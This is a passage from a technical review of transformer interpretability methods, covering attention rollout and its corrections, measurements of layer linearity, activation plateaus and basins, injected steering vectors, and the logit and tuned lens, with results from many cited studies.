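Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and last-layer attention was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The corresponding correlations with gradient-based scores were 0.46 and 0.54.

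The improvement is less impressive compared with the first layer, where raw attention alone reached 0.69 and 0.53. Neither method worked well on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when it was fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Abnar and Zuidema warned that they were making many simplifying assumptions, and that rollout would be biased towards early tokens in a decoder. Each position in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so any weight that reaches the first token stays there, and more accumulates with every layer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which investigates when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, found that rollout scores agreed well between models (median $r^2$ of 0.861) but predicted almost nothing about ablation attributions, which measure the effect of removing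 parts of the input ($r^2$ of at most 0.020). The bias towards early tokens may partly explain this result.

Results on images depend heavily on how the test removes information. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) applied rollout to a small vision transformer that classified defects on semiconductor wafers. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They removed pixels in order of their rollout score and averaged the predicted class's probability as they did so, so lower is better. When they set removed pixels to zero, rollout scored 0.221, while a gradient-based method scored 0.440 to 0.544 on three other networks. When they blurred the pixels instead, rollout scored 0.693, and the best of the other networks scored 0.559. Even when removed pixels were set to zero, rollout did much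 worse than a method that treats the vision transformer as a black box and tries thousands of random masks, which scored 0.093.

### Putting the missing parts back

Several methods keep the multiplication across layers but replace the attention weights with better estimates of what each layer passes on. They build on *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), which measured the length of the vector a head adds, $\lVert a_{ij} W_O W_V u_j \rVert$, instead of the weight $a_{ij}$ alone. This matters most for BERT's separator token, which gets very large attention weights. Its transformed vectors are short, and they tend to be shorter where the weights are larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). Attending to the separator therefore seems to be a way for a head to do almost nothing, but rollout counts it as strong influence.

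A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and the layer norm to the analysis. With the norm's scale frozen, the output of an attention block is an exact sum of one vector per input position. They split this sum into the part from the position itself and the part from other positions, and compared the lengths of the two. On average, the part from other positions made up 18.8% of their combined length in BERT-base and 16.2% in the similar model RoBERTa-base, whereas rollout's equal weighting implies about 48% in both.

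This error compounds with depth. If we treat these percentages as shares, the information that stays at its own position through all 12 layers of BERT-base makes up 8% of the final vector, compared with 0.03% under rollout's assumption.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) tested how much each correction helps. It applied rollout's multiplication to different per-layer matrices in fine-tuned BERT models and correlated the resulting token scores with gradient-based ones on sentiment (SST-2), logical inference (MNLI) and hate speech detection (HateXplain).

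| Per-layer matrix | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, equal residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, equal residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first layer norm | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both layer norms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

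Most of GlobEnc's improvement over attention rollout comes from including value vectors and residual weights. Adding only one of the layer's two layer normalizations eliminates this improvement, so accounting for more of a layer does not always give better results. GlobEnc still omits the direct effect of the MLP, whose nonlinearity prevents an exact split of its output by token.

Gradient scores only estimate influence. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead tested methods by deleting the tokens each ranked highest and measuring how far the predicted class's probability fell. They also introduced ALTI, which scores each position's vector by how close it lies to the attention block's output, and so takes direction into account as well as length. For BERT on SST-2, the average drop was 0.074 for rollout, 0.174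 for GlobEnc, 0.223 for the best gradient method and 0.317 for ALTI. GlobEnc was therefore worse than the best gradient method at finding the tokens that mattered, despite its high correlation with gradient scores. Adding the second layer norm to ALTI made almost no difference.

All these methods reduce each layer to a table of numbers before multiplying, which discards the directions of the vectors. Two contributions that would cancel in a later layer therefore still add up. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by carrying a separate vector for each input token through the whole model and converting it into an effect on the prediction only at the end. It consistently outperformed gradient-based and earlier vector-based methods in standard faithfulness tests.

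### Repeated averaging and the collapse that does not happen

Since every row of $\hat A^{\ell}$ is a set of non-negative weights that sum to one, rollout models each layer as a weighted average over positions. Repeated averaging tends to make everything alike. The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far this has gone by comparing the two most different rows $p_i$ and $p_k$ of a matrix $P$:

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

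The coefficient is 1 if any two rows do not overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. In the three-token example, both $\hat A^1$ and $\hat A^2$ have a coefficient of 1, because rows 1 and 3 do not overlap in either. In the product $R$ they overlap by 0.16, so the coefficient falls to 0.84.

In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) used this coefficient to analyse transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. They proved that when $\kappa(R)$ is small, every row of $R$ is close to the average row. In their trained models, the coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20. Accuracy barely changed, with a test $R^2$ of 0.69 at both depths. This is not strong evidence against rollout, because these models average all their tokens before predicting and do not need to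 keep them distinct.

The conflict is clearer in DINOv2-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, computed rollout between its image patches, averaged it over 512 images, and found a coefficient of 0.0022. A coefficient this small means that rollout gives every patch almost the same mixture of the input. If rollout described the whole computation, the patches would be nearly interchangeable, and researchers could not use their features to label individual pixels and estimate their depth, as they do now. Averaging over images can hide differences within each image, but Rola's bounds imply that the mean coefficient for single images is still small, at most 0.065.

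Rola concludes that whatever keeps the patches apart must lie in the parts that rollout omits, such as the value projections, the MLPs and the norms. DINOv2 also scales each branch by learned factors, so its residual weight is not one half. A small example shows how much the value projections alone can matter. Suppose two tokens attend only to each other:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12(I + A) = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

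Mixing $A$ with the identity lowers its coefficient from 1 to 0, so one step of rollout removes the whole difference between the tokens. In an actual attention block with combined matrix $M$, the new vectors are $x_1 + Mx_2$ and $x_2 + Mx_1$, and their difference is $(I - M)(x_1 - x_2)$. This vanishes only if $M$ leaves $x_1 - x_2$ unchanged. If $M = \tfrac12 I$, half the difference survives, and if $M = -I$, the difference doubles, which averaging can never do.

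The swap is also an extreme case for the bound that Biccari and colleagues use to follow the coefficient through the layers, $\kappa(\tfrac12(I+A)) \le \tfrac12(1+\kappa(A))$. The bound gives 1 here, while the true value is 0. Rola proved that the two sides are equal exactly when, in some pair of tokens with the most different rows, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. For attention between image patches, this condition held in 24,566 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer across three sizes of DINOv2. A loose bound therefore does not explain the near-collapse in DINOv2-L, which Rola presents as a caution about the rollout framework itself.

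### Gradient-weighted rollout

Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), a widely used variant, tries to make rollout specific to a prediction. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, keeps the positive values and averages over heads. Calling the result $G_\ell$, GAE multiplies the matrices $I + G_\ell$ across layers. For three layers, this gives

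$$(I+G_3)(I+G_2)(I+G_1) = I + (G_1+G_2+G_3) + (G_3G_2+G_3G_1+G_2G_1) + G_3G_2G_1$$

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argue that the products make no sense. An entry of $G_\ell$ is already a contribution to the output, so if the model predicts a length in metres, the formula adds metres to square metres and cubic metres. In practice the products hardly affect the result. Over 5,000 images, the average entry of $G_\ell$ in a standard vision transformer was 0.00002, and adding up the $G_\ell$ without the products gave nearly identical results in deletion tests. But rollout was meant to trace which input tokens had already mixed into each position, and the sum only credits the positions that each layer read from.

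The products can also dominate. In a linear model with three tokens and fixed attention weights, Cui and Fan found that GAE split the credit between the second and third tokens about 49 to 51. When they multiplied all the inputs by 10,000, the split became 36 to 64, although scaling all inputs equally does not change their relative contributions in a linear model.

### Rollout as a description of mixing

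Biccari and colleagues defend a narrower use of rollout, as a summary of how attention passes information between tokens. They explicitly do not treat it as a causal explanation or a faithful attribution of the model's output. The average row of $R$ was seven to nine times further from uniform in their trained models than in randomly initialised ones, which is some evidence that the summary reflects training.

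They also compared rollout's ranking of the 72 variables with a gradient-based one. On average, the two rankings shared between half and about three quarters of their top six variables, depending on the model's depth. Over all 72 variables, the rank correlation was close to zero.

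## Measuring how linear trained layers are

Attention rollout relies on linear propagation. The architecture does not guarantee this, but training could produce nearly linear layers. Some researchers have tested this by fitting a linear map from a layer's inputs to its outputs and measuring how much of the output it explains. Others have changed an activation and tracked the effect through later layers. The linear maps often fit very well, but changing activations reveals large departures from linearity.

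### The linearity score

The best-known result of this kind comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, who compared the residual stream before and after each layer in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other decoders. Let $X$ hold the stream before a layer, with one row per token, and let $Y$ hold it afterwards. They subtracted the mean from each column and divided each matrix by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which gives $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. The linearity score is

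$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2$$

where $A$ can be any matrix. This equals the $R^2$ of the best affine map from $X$ to $Y$. The scores were close to 1 in every decoder they tested, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99.

A score this high gives little information about what the layer computes, because the residual connection carries the input forward unchanged. Suppose the stream is a single number $x$, equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a layer adds $0.4|x|$ to it.

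| Input $x$ | Layer's contribution | Output | Best affine fit, $x + 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The fit has a mean squared error of 0.04 and the output has a variance of 2.54, so the score is $1 - 0.04/2.54 \approx 0.984$. But the variance of the layer's contribution is also 0.04, so the fit explains none of it. Subtracting the stream from the output leaves the error the same and reduces the variance we compare it with from 2.54 to 0.04. In general, if a layer's contribution is uncorrelated with the stream and has $r^2$ times its variance, the score is at least $1/(1+r^2)$. A contribution one tenth the size of the stream therefore scores at least 0.99, even if no linear map can predict any of it.

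Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed this problem. They found that the layers' contributions were small compared with the stream, and that linearity fell significantly when they subtracted each layer's input from its output. The linearity score for the whole stream also fell on average during pretraining. Fine-tuning made the contributions more linear in all seven models and on all four tasks they tried, raising the score by 0.004 to 0.382.

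The score can also be high because there are too few tokens. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) used the same measure and found almost perfect linearity in two models that process both text and images. It used 1,563 text tokens, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. With fewer tokens than dimensions, a linear map can generally fit any outputs exactly, even random ones. The 21,964 image tokens are a fairer test, but a map fitted to pure noise would still explain about 19% of the variance in that sample. Measuring $R^2$ on tokens not used in the fit avoids this problem.

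### MLPs on their own

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) studied only the MLPs, without attention or the residual connection. Whipp recorded the inputs and outputs of all 12 MLPs in each of three small models on about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, computed the best affine map for each MLP exactly, and measured its $R^2$ on held-out tokens.

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
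|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Linearity follows no common pattern across depth. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, number of layers and activation function (GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU), but their profiles are very different. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and not architectural. The comparison rules out the activation function as the explanation, but not other differences in design, such as Pythia's use of parallel attention and MLP. Within a model, the profile hardly depends on the text. Profiles from *Moby-Dick* and from a book of mathematical puzzles correlated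 at 0.95 to 0.99 with those from Wikipedia.

The 0.996 for GPT-2's layer 2 is misleading. $R^2$ weights each output coordinate by its variance, and a few coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest. Whipp computed $R^2$ separately for each of the 768 coordinates and found a median of only 0.16 in that layer. A map that used a single direction achieved at least 90% of the full map's $R^2$. If one coordinate held 99.5% of the variance and the map predicted it perfectly, the overall score would be 0.996 even with an $R^2$ of 0.16 on every other coordinate. Pythia's layer 0 has a lower overall score, 0.92, but is much more linear on a typical coordinate, with a median of 0.89.

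Outlier coordinates can also make a layer look less linear than it is when the linear map is fitted by gradient descent, because they slow the fitting. After 3,000 training steps, a linear map for GPT-2's layer 1 had reached an $R^2$ of about 0.25, while the exact solution has an $R^2$ of 0.95.

Whipp also tested whether simple terms, such as products of pairs of inputs, could explain what the linear maps missed. Adding 16 product terms to the best linear map raised $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in the median layer and by at most 0.13. In TinyLlama, a larger model (1.1 billion parameters), linear maps explained 4% to 7% of the variance in the two MLPs tested.

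### Replacing MLPs with linear maps

A more practical test is to replace the original MLP with the fitted map and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP at a time in six models, using affine maps fitted on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

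| Model | MLPs tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% | 513.2% |

In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one MLP from layer 7 to layer 15 degraded the model by less than 4%, but replacing the MLP in layer 0 destroyed its performance. GPT-2 Large had no layer whose replacement was this damaging.

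These averages hide a lot of variation between tokens. For layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement raised the loss by only 0.003 on the median token, but by at least 0.45 on the worst 5%. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear MLP and checked them on other Wikipedia articles. The correlation between the two sets of loss increases was 0.04. Whether a token needs the nonlinearity therefore seems to depend on its context, so we can't use a list of "linear" tokens to decide where a linear approximation is safe.

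Balogh goes further and argues that some of the MLPs are "actively harmful". Replacing four of them with fixed linear maps and fine-tuning the rest of GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by 10.2% relative to the original model, and by 13.5% with longer training. But fine-tuning the model without replacing anything lowered it by 14.8%. The only version that beat this control, with a reduction of 17.3%, kept the original MLPs and learned how to mix their outputs with those of the linear maps. This supports using less nonlinearity in some layers, but not the claim that removing it from those layers improves the model.

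### Whole layers, and several at once

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) fitted linear maps to whole layers, including attention, after subtracting the residual. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, $R^2$ rose with depth, from 0.17 in layer 0 to 0.45 in layer 5, 0.58 in layer 15, 0.64 in layer 25 and 0.93 in layer 31. In GPT-2, $R^2$ was about 0.95 at every depth.

The GPT-2 figure is hard to reconcile with Whipp's 0.22 for the MLP in layer 8. The gap may be partly because the two studies measured different things, since a layer's total contribution can be easier to predict than its MLP's. The scoring also differs, because Salfati's formula compares the error with the total squared size of the contribution without subtracting the mean, so predicting a constant can score well. If a coordinate is always 10 give or take 1, predicting 10 every time scores 0.99. GPT-2's outliers are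 extreme, with two of 768 directions accounting for 90% of the stream's variance after layer 3.

The model's predictions also depend on directions with less variance. Salfati kept only the eight directions with the most variance in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-2. These held about 95% of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. Even with 256 directions, which held about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. A linear map can therefore have a very high $R^2$ and still lose information that later layers need.

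Whipp found the same mismatch when replacing MLPs. In layer 0 of llama-160m, a map with an $R^2$ of 0.96 added 76 to a perplexity of 41. In TinyLlama, maps with an $R^2$ of 0.07 or less added only 3 to 5 to a perplexity of 20. An error in an early layer affects everything computed after it, whereas a poor approximation of a small contribution may hardly matter, because the residual connection preserves the rest of the stream. A small increase in perplexity is thus weak evidence that an MLP is linear, since the model may just not depend much on that MLP. Comparing the linear map with deletion helps to separate these possibilities. In Mistral's last layer, Salfati found that skipping the MLP added 3.05 to perplexity, while replacing the entire layer with a linear map added only 1.71, so the map must reproduce something useful.

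Good approximations of single layers do not combine well. Salfati replaced five layers one after another in one of two models (the paper doesn't specify which). The $R^2$ of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement leaves an error in the residual stream, so the next layer receives inputs unlike those it received in the original model. Balogh saw a similar effect in GPT-2 Medium, where replacing 12 MLPs at once raised perplexity by 246%, although replacing most of them individually raised it by only a few percent. Brief fine-tuning reduced the increase to 72%.

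All fitted maps have this limit. They describe a layer's outputs for the activations it normally receives, and edits can produce activations outside that range. Even within the range, a map can fit the outputs well and still mispredict the effect of a change. In the earlier example with $0.4|x|$, the best fit has a slope of 1, so it predicts that raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. The true increase is 0.14 when $x$ is positive and 0.06 when it is negative. Linear propagation is a claim about how outputs respond to such changes, so a direct test has to change the activations.

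### Activation plateaus

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer for pairs of prompts, giving activations $A$ and $B$ for each pair. They then ran the first prompt with $A$ replaced by $A + \alpha(B - A)$, for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final residual stream moved from its original value. If activations propagate linearly, this distance is proportional to $\alpha$.

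In Qwen2-0.5B, the distance grew almost in proportion for similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", but not for dissimilar ones. With "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" replacing "very", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Researchers call the flat parts activation plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues call the surrounding sets of activations stable regions.

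They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma. The regions are large. Moving between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's MLP switched sign. Golden's local matrix therefore changes many times within a region without much effect on the output.

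A plateau is compatible with a linear approximation only locally. The matrix $T$ is close to zero along the path inside the region and very large at the boundary, so no single $T$ works for both, although linear propagation requires one.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. The plateaus became flatter and the jumps sharper with each layer between the change and the measurement. Holding the attention outputs constant during the interpolation changed the curves little, but holding the MLP outputs constant made the plateaus disappear. Layer norm does not seem to be necessary, since Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 Large without it gave nearly the same curves.

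GPT-2 Large is also the model in which Balogh could replace any single MLP for at most 3.7%. These findings are compatible because small departures from linearity add up over many layers. Suppose each layer maps a number $u$ between 0 and 1 to

$$g(u) = u - 0.1\sin(2\pi u)$$

For evenly spread inputs, the best affine fit to $g$ has an $R^2$ of 0.98. But four such layers in a row turn an input of 0.25 into 0.15, then 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01, and by symmetry they turn 0.75 into 0.99. The slope of the four layers together is about 0.02 at either end and 7 in the middle. A real model has dozens of layers, so a good affine fit to each layer doesn't guarantee that a change will propagate linearly through all of them.

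### Do feature directions get special treatment?

Superposition is one explanation for plateaus. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so features interfere with one another's readouts. A network that computes with such features needs to suppress this interference while preserving the real signals. Theoretical work therefore predicts a kind of error correction, in which later layers respond more to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change spread over several.

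Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. In their main experiment, they rotated the activation after an early layer of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the stream moved near the end of the model. They recorded how large the rotation had to be before this movement crossed a threshold marking the edge of the plateau. They did this for two directions separately and then for their mixtures.

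Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of change along the two directions, each divided by the amount that breaks the plateau on its own. The researchers fitted the edge of the plateau with the curve

$$a^p + b^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, the curve is a circle, and a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. If $p$ is larger, a mixture has to be larger to break the plateau. Linear propagation predicts $p = 2$ when the two directions have unrelated effects, because the length of $T\delta$ then follows Pythagoras' theorem.

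| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between contrasting prompts (such as "he" and "she") | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen to have large downstream effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
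| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrasting prompts held in five other models and across different layers, thresholds and ways of measuring the response. As the researchers rotated the directions from contrasting prompts towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily to about 2. The differences between random prompts are the most informative control, because they come from real activations and lack only a shared concept.

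However, the effect is small. An equal mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a pure change, or about 1.05 times as large at the median $p$ of 2.30. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true $p$ is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's real features. In a small denoising network whose features they knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

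They also discuss other explanations, including that natural activations may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface and that later layers may simply push stray activations back towards it. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high $p$ turned up some that did not behave like features, so a high $p$ is not enough to identify a feature. For linear propagation, the plateaus matter more than the exponent. An exponent of 2 for random directions does not mean that the model responds linearly to them, because a response can depend only on the size of a change and still have a sharp threshold.

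### Basins around natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the space around activations in Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation $x$ around a circle of constant length,

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat x\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

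where $\hat x$ is the direction of $x$ and $u$ is a direction at right angles to it. They passed each point through one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as $\theta$ changed. If the layers acted as one linear map, the speed would follow a smooth curve fixed by that map, and nothing would mark out the activations that real text produces.

The speed was low around natural activations and peaked at about 90 degrees on either side. Finlayson and colleagues call these low-speed areas basins, because the layers bring nearby points closer together relative to points further away. Two natural activations usually lay in separate basins, with a band of high speed between them.

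For comparison, they generated random activations with the same mean and covariances as natural ones. These also fell in a low-speed area, but pairs generally shared one basin. The height of the barrier between two activations distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. (The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial one.) The artificial activations also tended to shrink as they passed through a layer, whereas natural ones grew moderately. After more layers, their growth became more like that of natural activations, which suggests that the layers were moving them towards the natural regions.

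The only properties of the inputs that affect a least-squares fit are their means and covariances, but artificial activations can match natural ones in both and still produce a different response from the model. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built activations from learned features by combining directions from a sparse autoencoder, and found that these also lacked plateaus like those around real activations.

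Steering vectors may also work by carrying an activation from one basin into another. In Llama 3.1 8B, Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek text. They adjusted the strength of an English-to-Chinese vector for each activation so that the activation landed at the lowest-speed point of the next basin. On text from a new source, 77.9% of the predicted tokens were Chinese, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the basins affect the output. Under this account, a fixed vector works if it happens to move the activation across the boundary, so its success is not evidence that the response is proportional to the vector's strength. Many of the mapping experiments removed the preceding context to isolate the MLPs, and the researchers describe the work as largely exploratory.

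### Injected vectors that fade

If later layers correct changes, the trace of an added vector should weaken with depth. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B while studying whether the model can report changes to its own activations. They added a vector for a concept, such as "betrayal", at the tokens of one sentence. At each later layer, they subtracted the ordinary run's residual stream from the altered run's and measured how much of the difference still pointed along the added vector. This amount decayed roughly exponentially with depth, and the directions of the two streams became more similar.

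Fading alone does not contradict linear propagation, because a fixed matrix that halves a direction at every layer also produces exponential decay. To distinguish linear from nonlinear propagation, we would need to know whether the decay rate depends on the vector's strength or on the context. But the decay contradicts the simpler idea that an added vector stays in the residual stream unchanged until the end.

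Information from an added vector can remain in the model after the vector itself fades. When Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences at layer 2, the model could identify the right sentence in up to 88% of cases. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in the next layer shifted its attention most strongly towards the altered one. By the time the vector had faded at its original position, its effects had spread to other positions and directions.

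### Correction and self-repair

Later layers also cancel parts of what earlier ones write in ordinary runs, including in models larger than GELU-4L. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of different layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, while layers further apart did not. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2, with values as low as −0.4. Two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models on this point.

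The cancellation is learned, since in OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's cancellation changed roughly in proportion. They also used the matrix of derivatives to find some directions that the next layer cancelled one for one and a smaller set that it reinforced.

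A proportional correction is consistent with linear propagation. If a later layer always removes 90% of what an earlier layer wrote, the combined effect is still linear but one tenth as large, and the matrix $T$ has to include the correction.

In a related phenomenon called self-repair, later components compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one, as may have happened in Oskin's experiments. Self-repair can be linear too, but not if a backup component becomes active only when the original is missing. Suppose one component normally writes 1 unit along some direction, and a backup writes $\max(0, 1 - a)$ along the same direction, where $a$ is the amount the first one actually wrote. The total stays at 1 if a researcher removes the first component, but rises to 2 if the researcher doubles its output.

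## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens and tuned lens

The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so we can apply the final norm $N$ and the unembedding $W_U$ to an earlier vector and see which tokens come out. The blogger nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called the method the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = W_U\,N(x^{\ell})$$

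Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so the model's actual logits are $W_U\,N(x^{\ell} + r^{\ell})$, where $r^{\ell}$ is the sum of everything the later sublayers add. The logit lens sets $r^{\ell}$ to zero.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, most of the results made sense. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and later layers improved on those. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later became "oregressive". The eventual answer was usually near the top of the list by the middle layers. But on a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers. nostalgebraist warned that activations probably contain other information that a list of tokens cannot show.

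### What the logit lens assumes

Treating $W_U\,N(x^{\ell})$ as the model's prediction so far assumes that all layers share one coordinate system, so that the direction that raises a token's logit at the end also represents that token in intermediate layers. Treating it as an estimate of the final prediction also assumes that the remaining layers change the prediction little. If only the second assumption fails, the lens may still correctly describe an unfinished computation, but if the first fails, the lens can misread information that is fully present.

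A small example shows how. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and the rows of $W_U$ are $(1, 0)$ for "Paris" and $(0, 1)$ for "Rome". At a middle layer the stream is $(1, 3)$. A later layer adds $(2, -4)$, which gives $(3, -1)$, and the model predicts "Paris". The logit lens at the middle layer scores "Rome" 3 and "Paris" 1, so it shows "Rome". (The norm rescales both scores equally and doesn't affect the order.)

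Now suppose the later layer turns $(a, b)$ into $(b, -a)$ for every input. This is a 90-degree rotation, so the middle layer already contained everything needed for the prediction. But if the vectors $(a, b)$ are spread evenly over all directions, the lens agrees with the model only half the time, no better than chance. Rotating the vector before unembedding it would make the lens always agree with the model.

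nostalgebraist raised the possibility of such rotations and suggested two reasons why GPT-2 avoids them. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream as it is. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours many small changes over one large one, since ten changes of size 0.1 cost a tenth as much as one change of size 1. These are only tendencies, and the architecture does not guarantee a shared coordinate system.

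### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked much worse on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token.

The logit lens was also biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text and compared these averages with the model's own, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differ by only 0.0068 bits.

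The tuned lens adds an affine map for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = W_U\,N(A_{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

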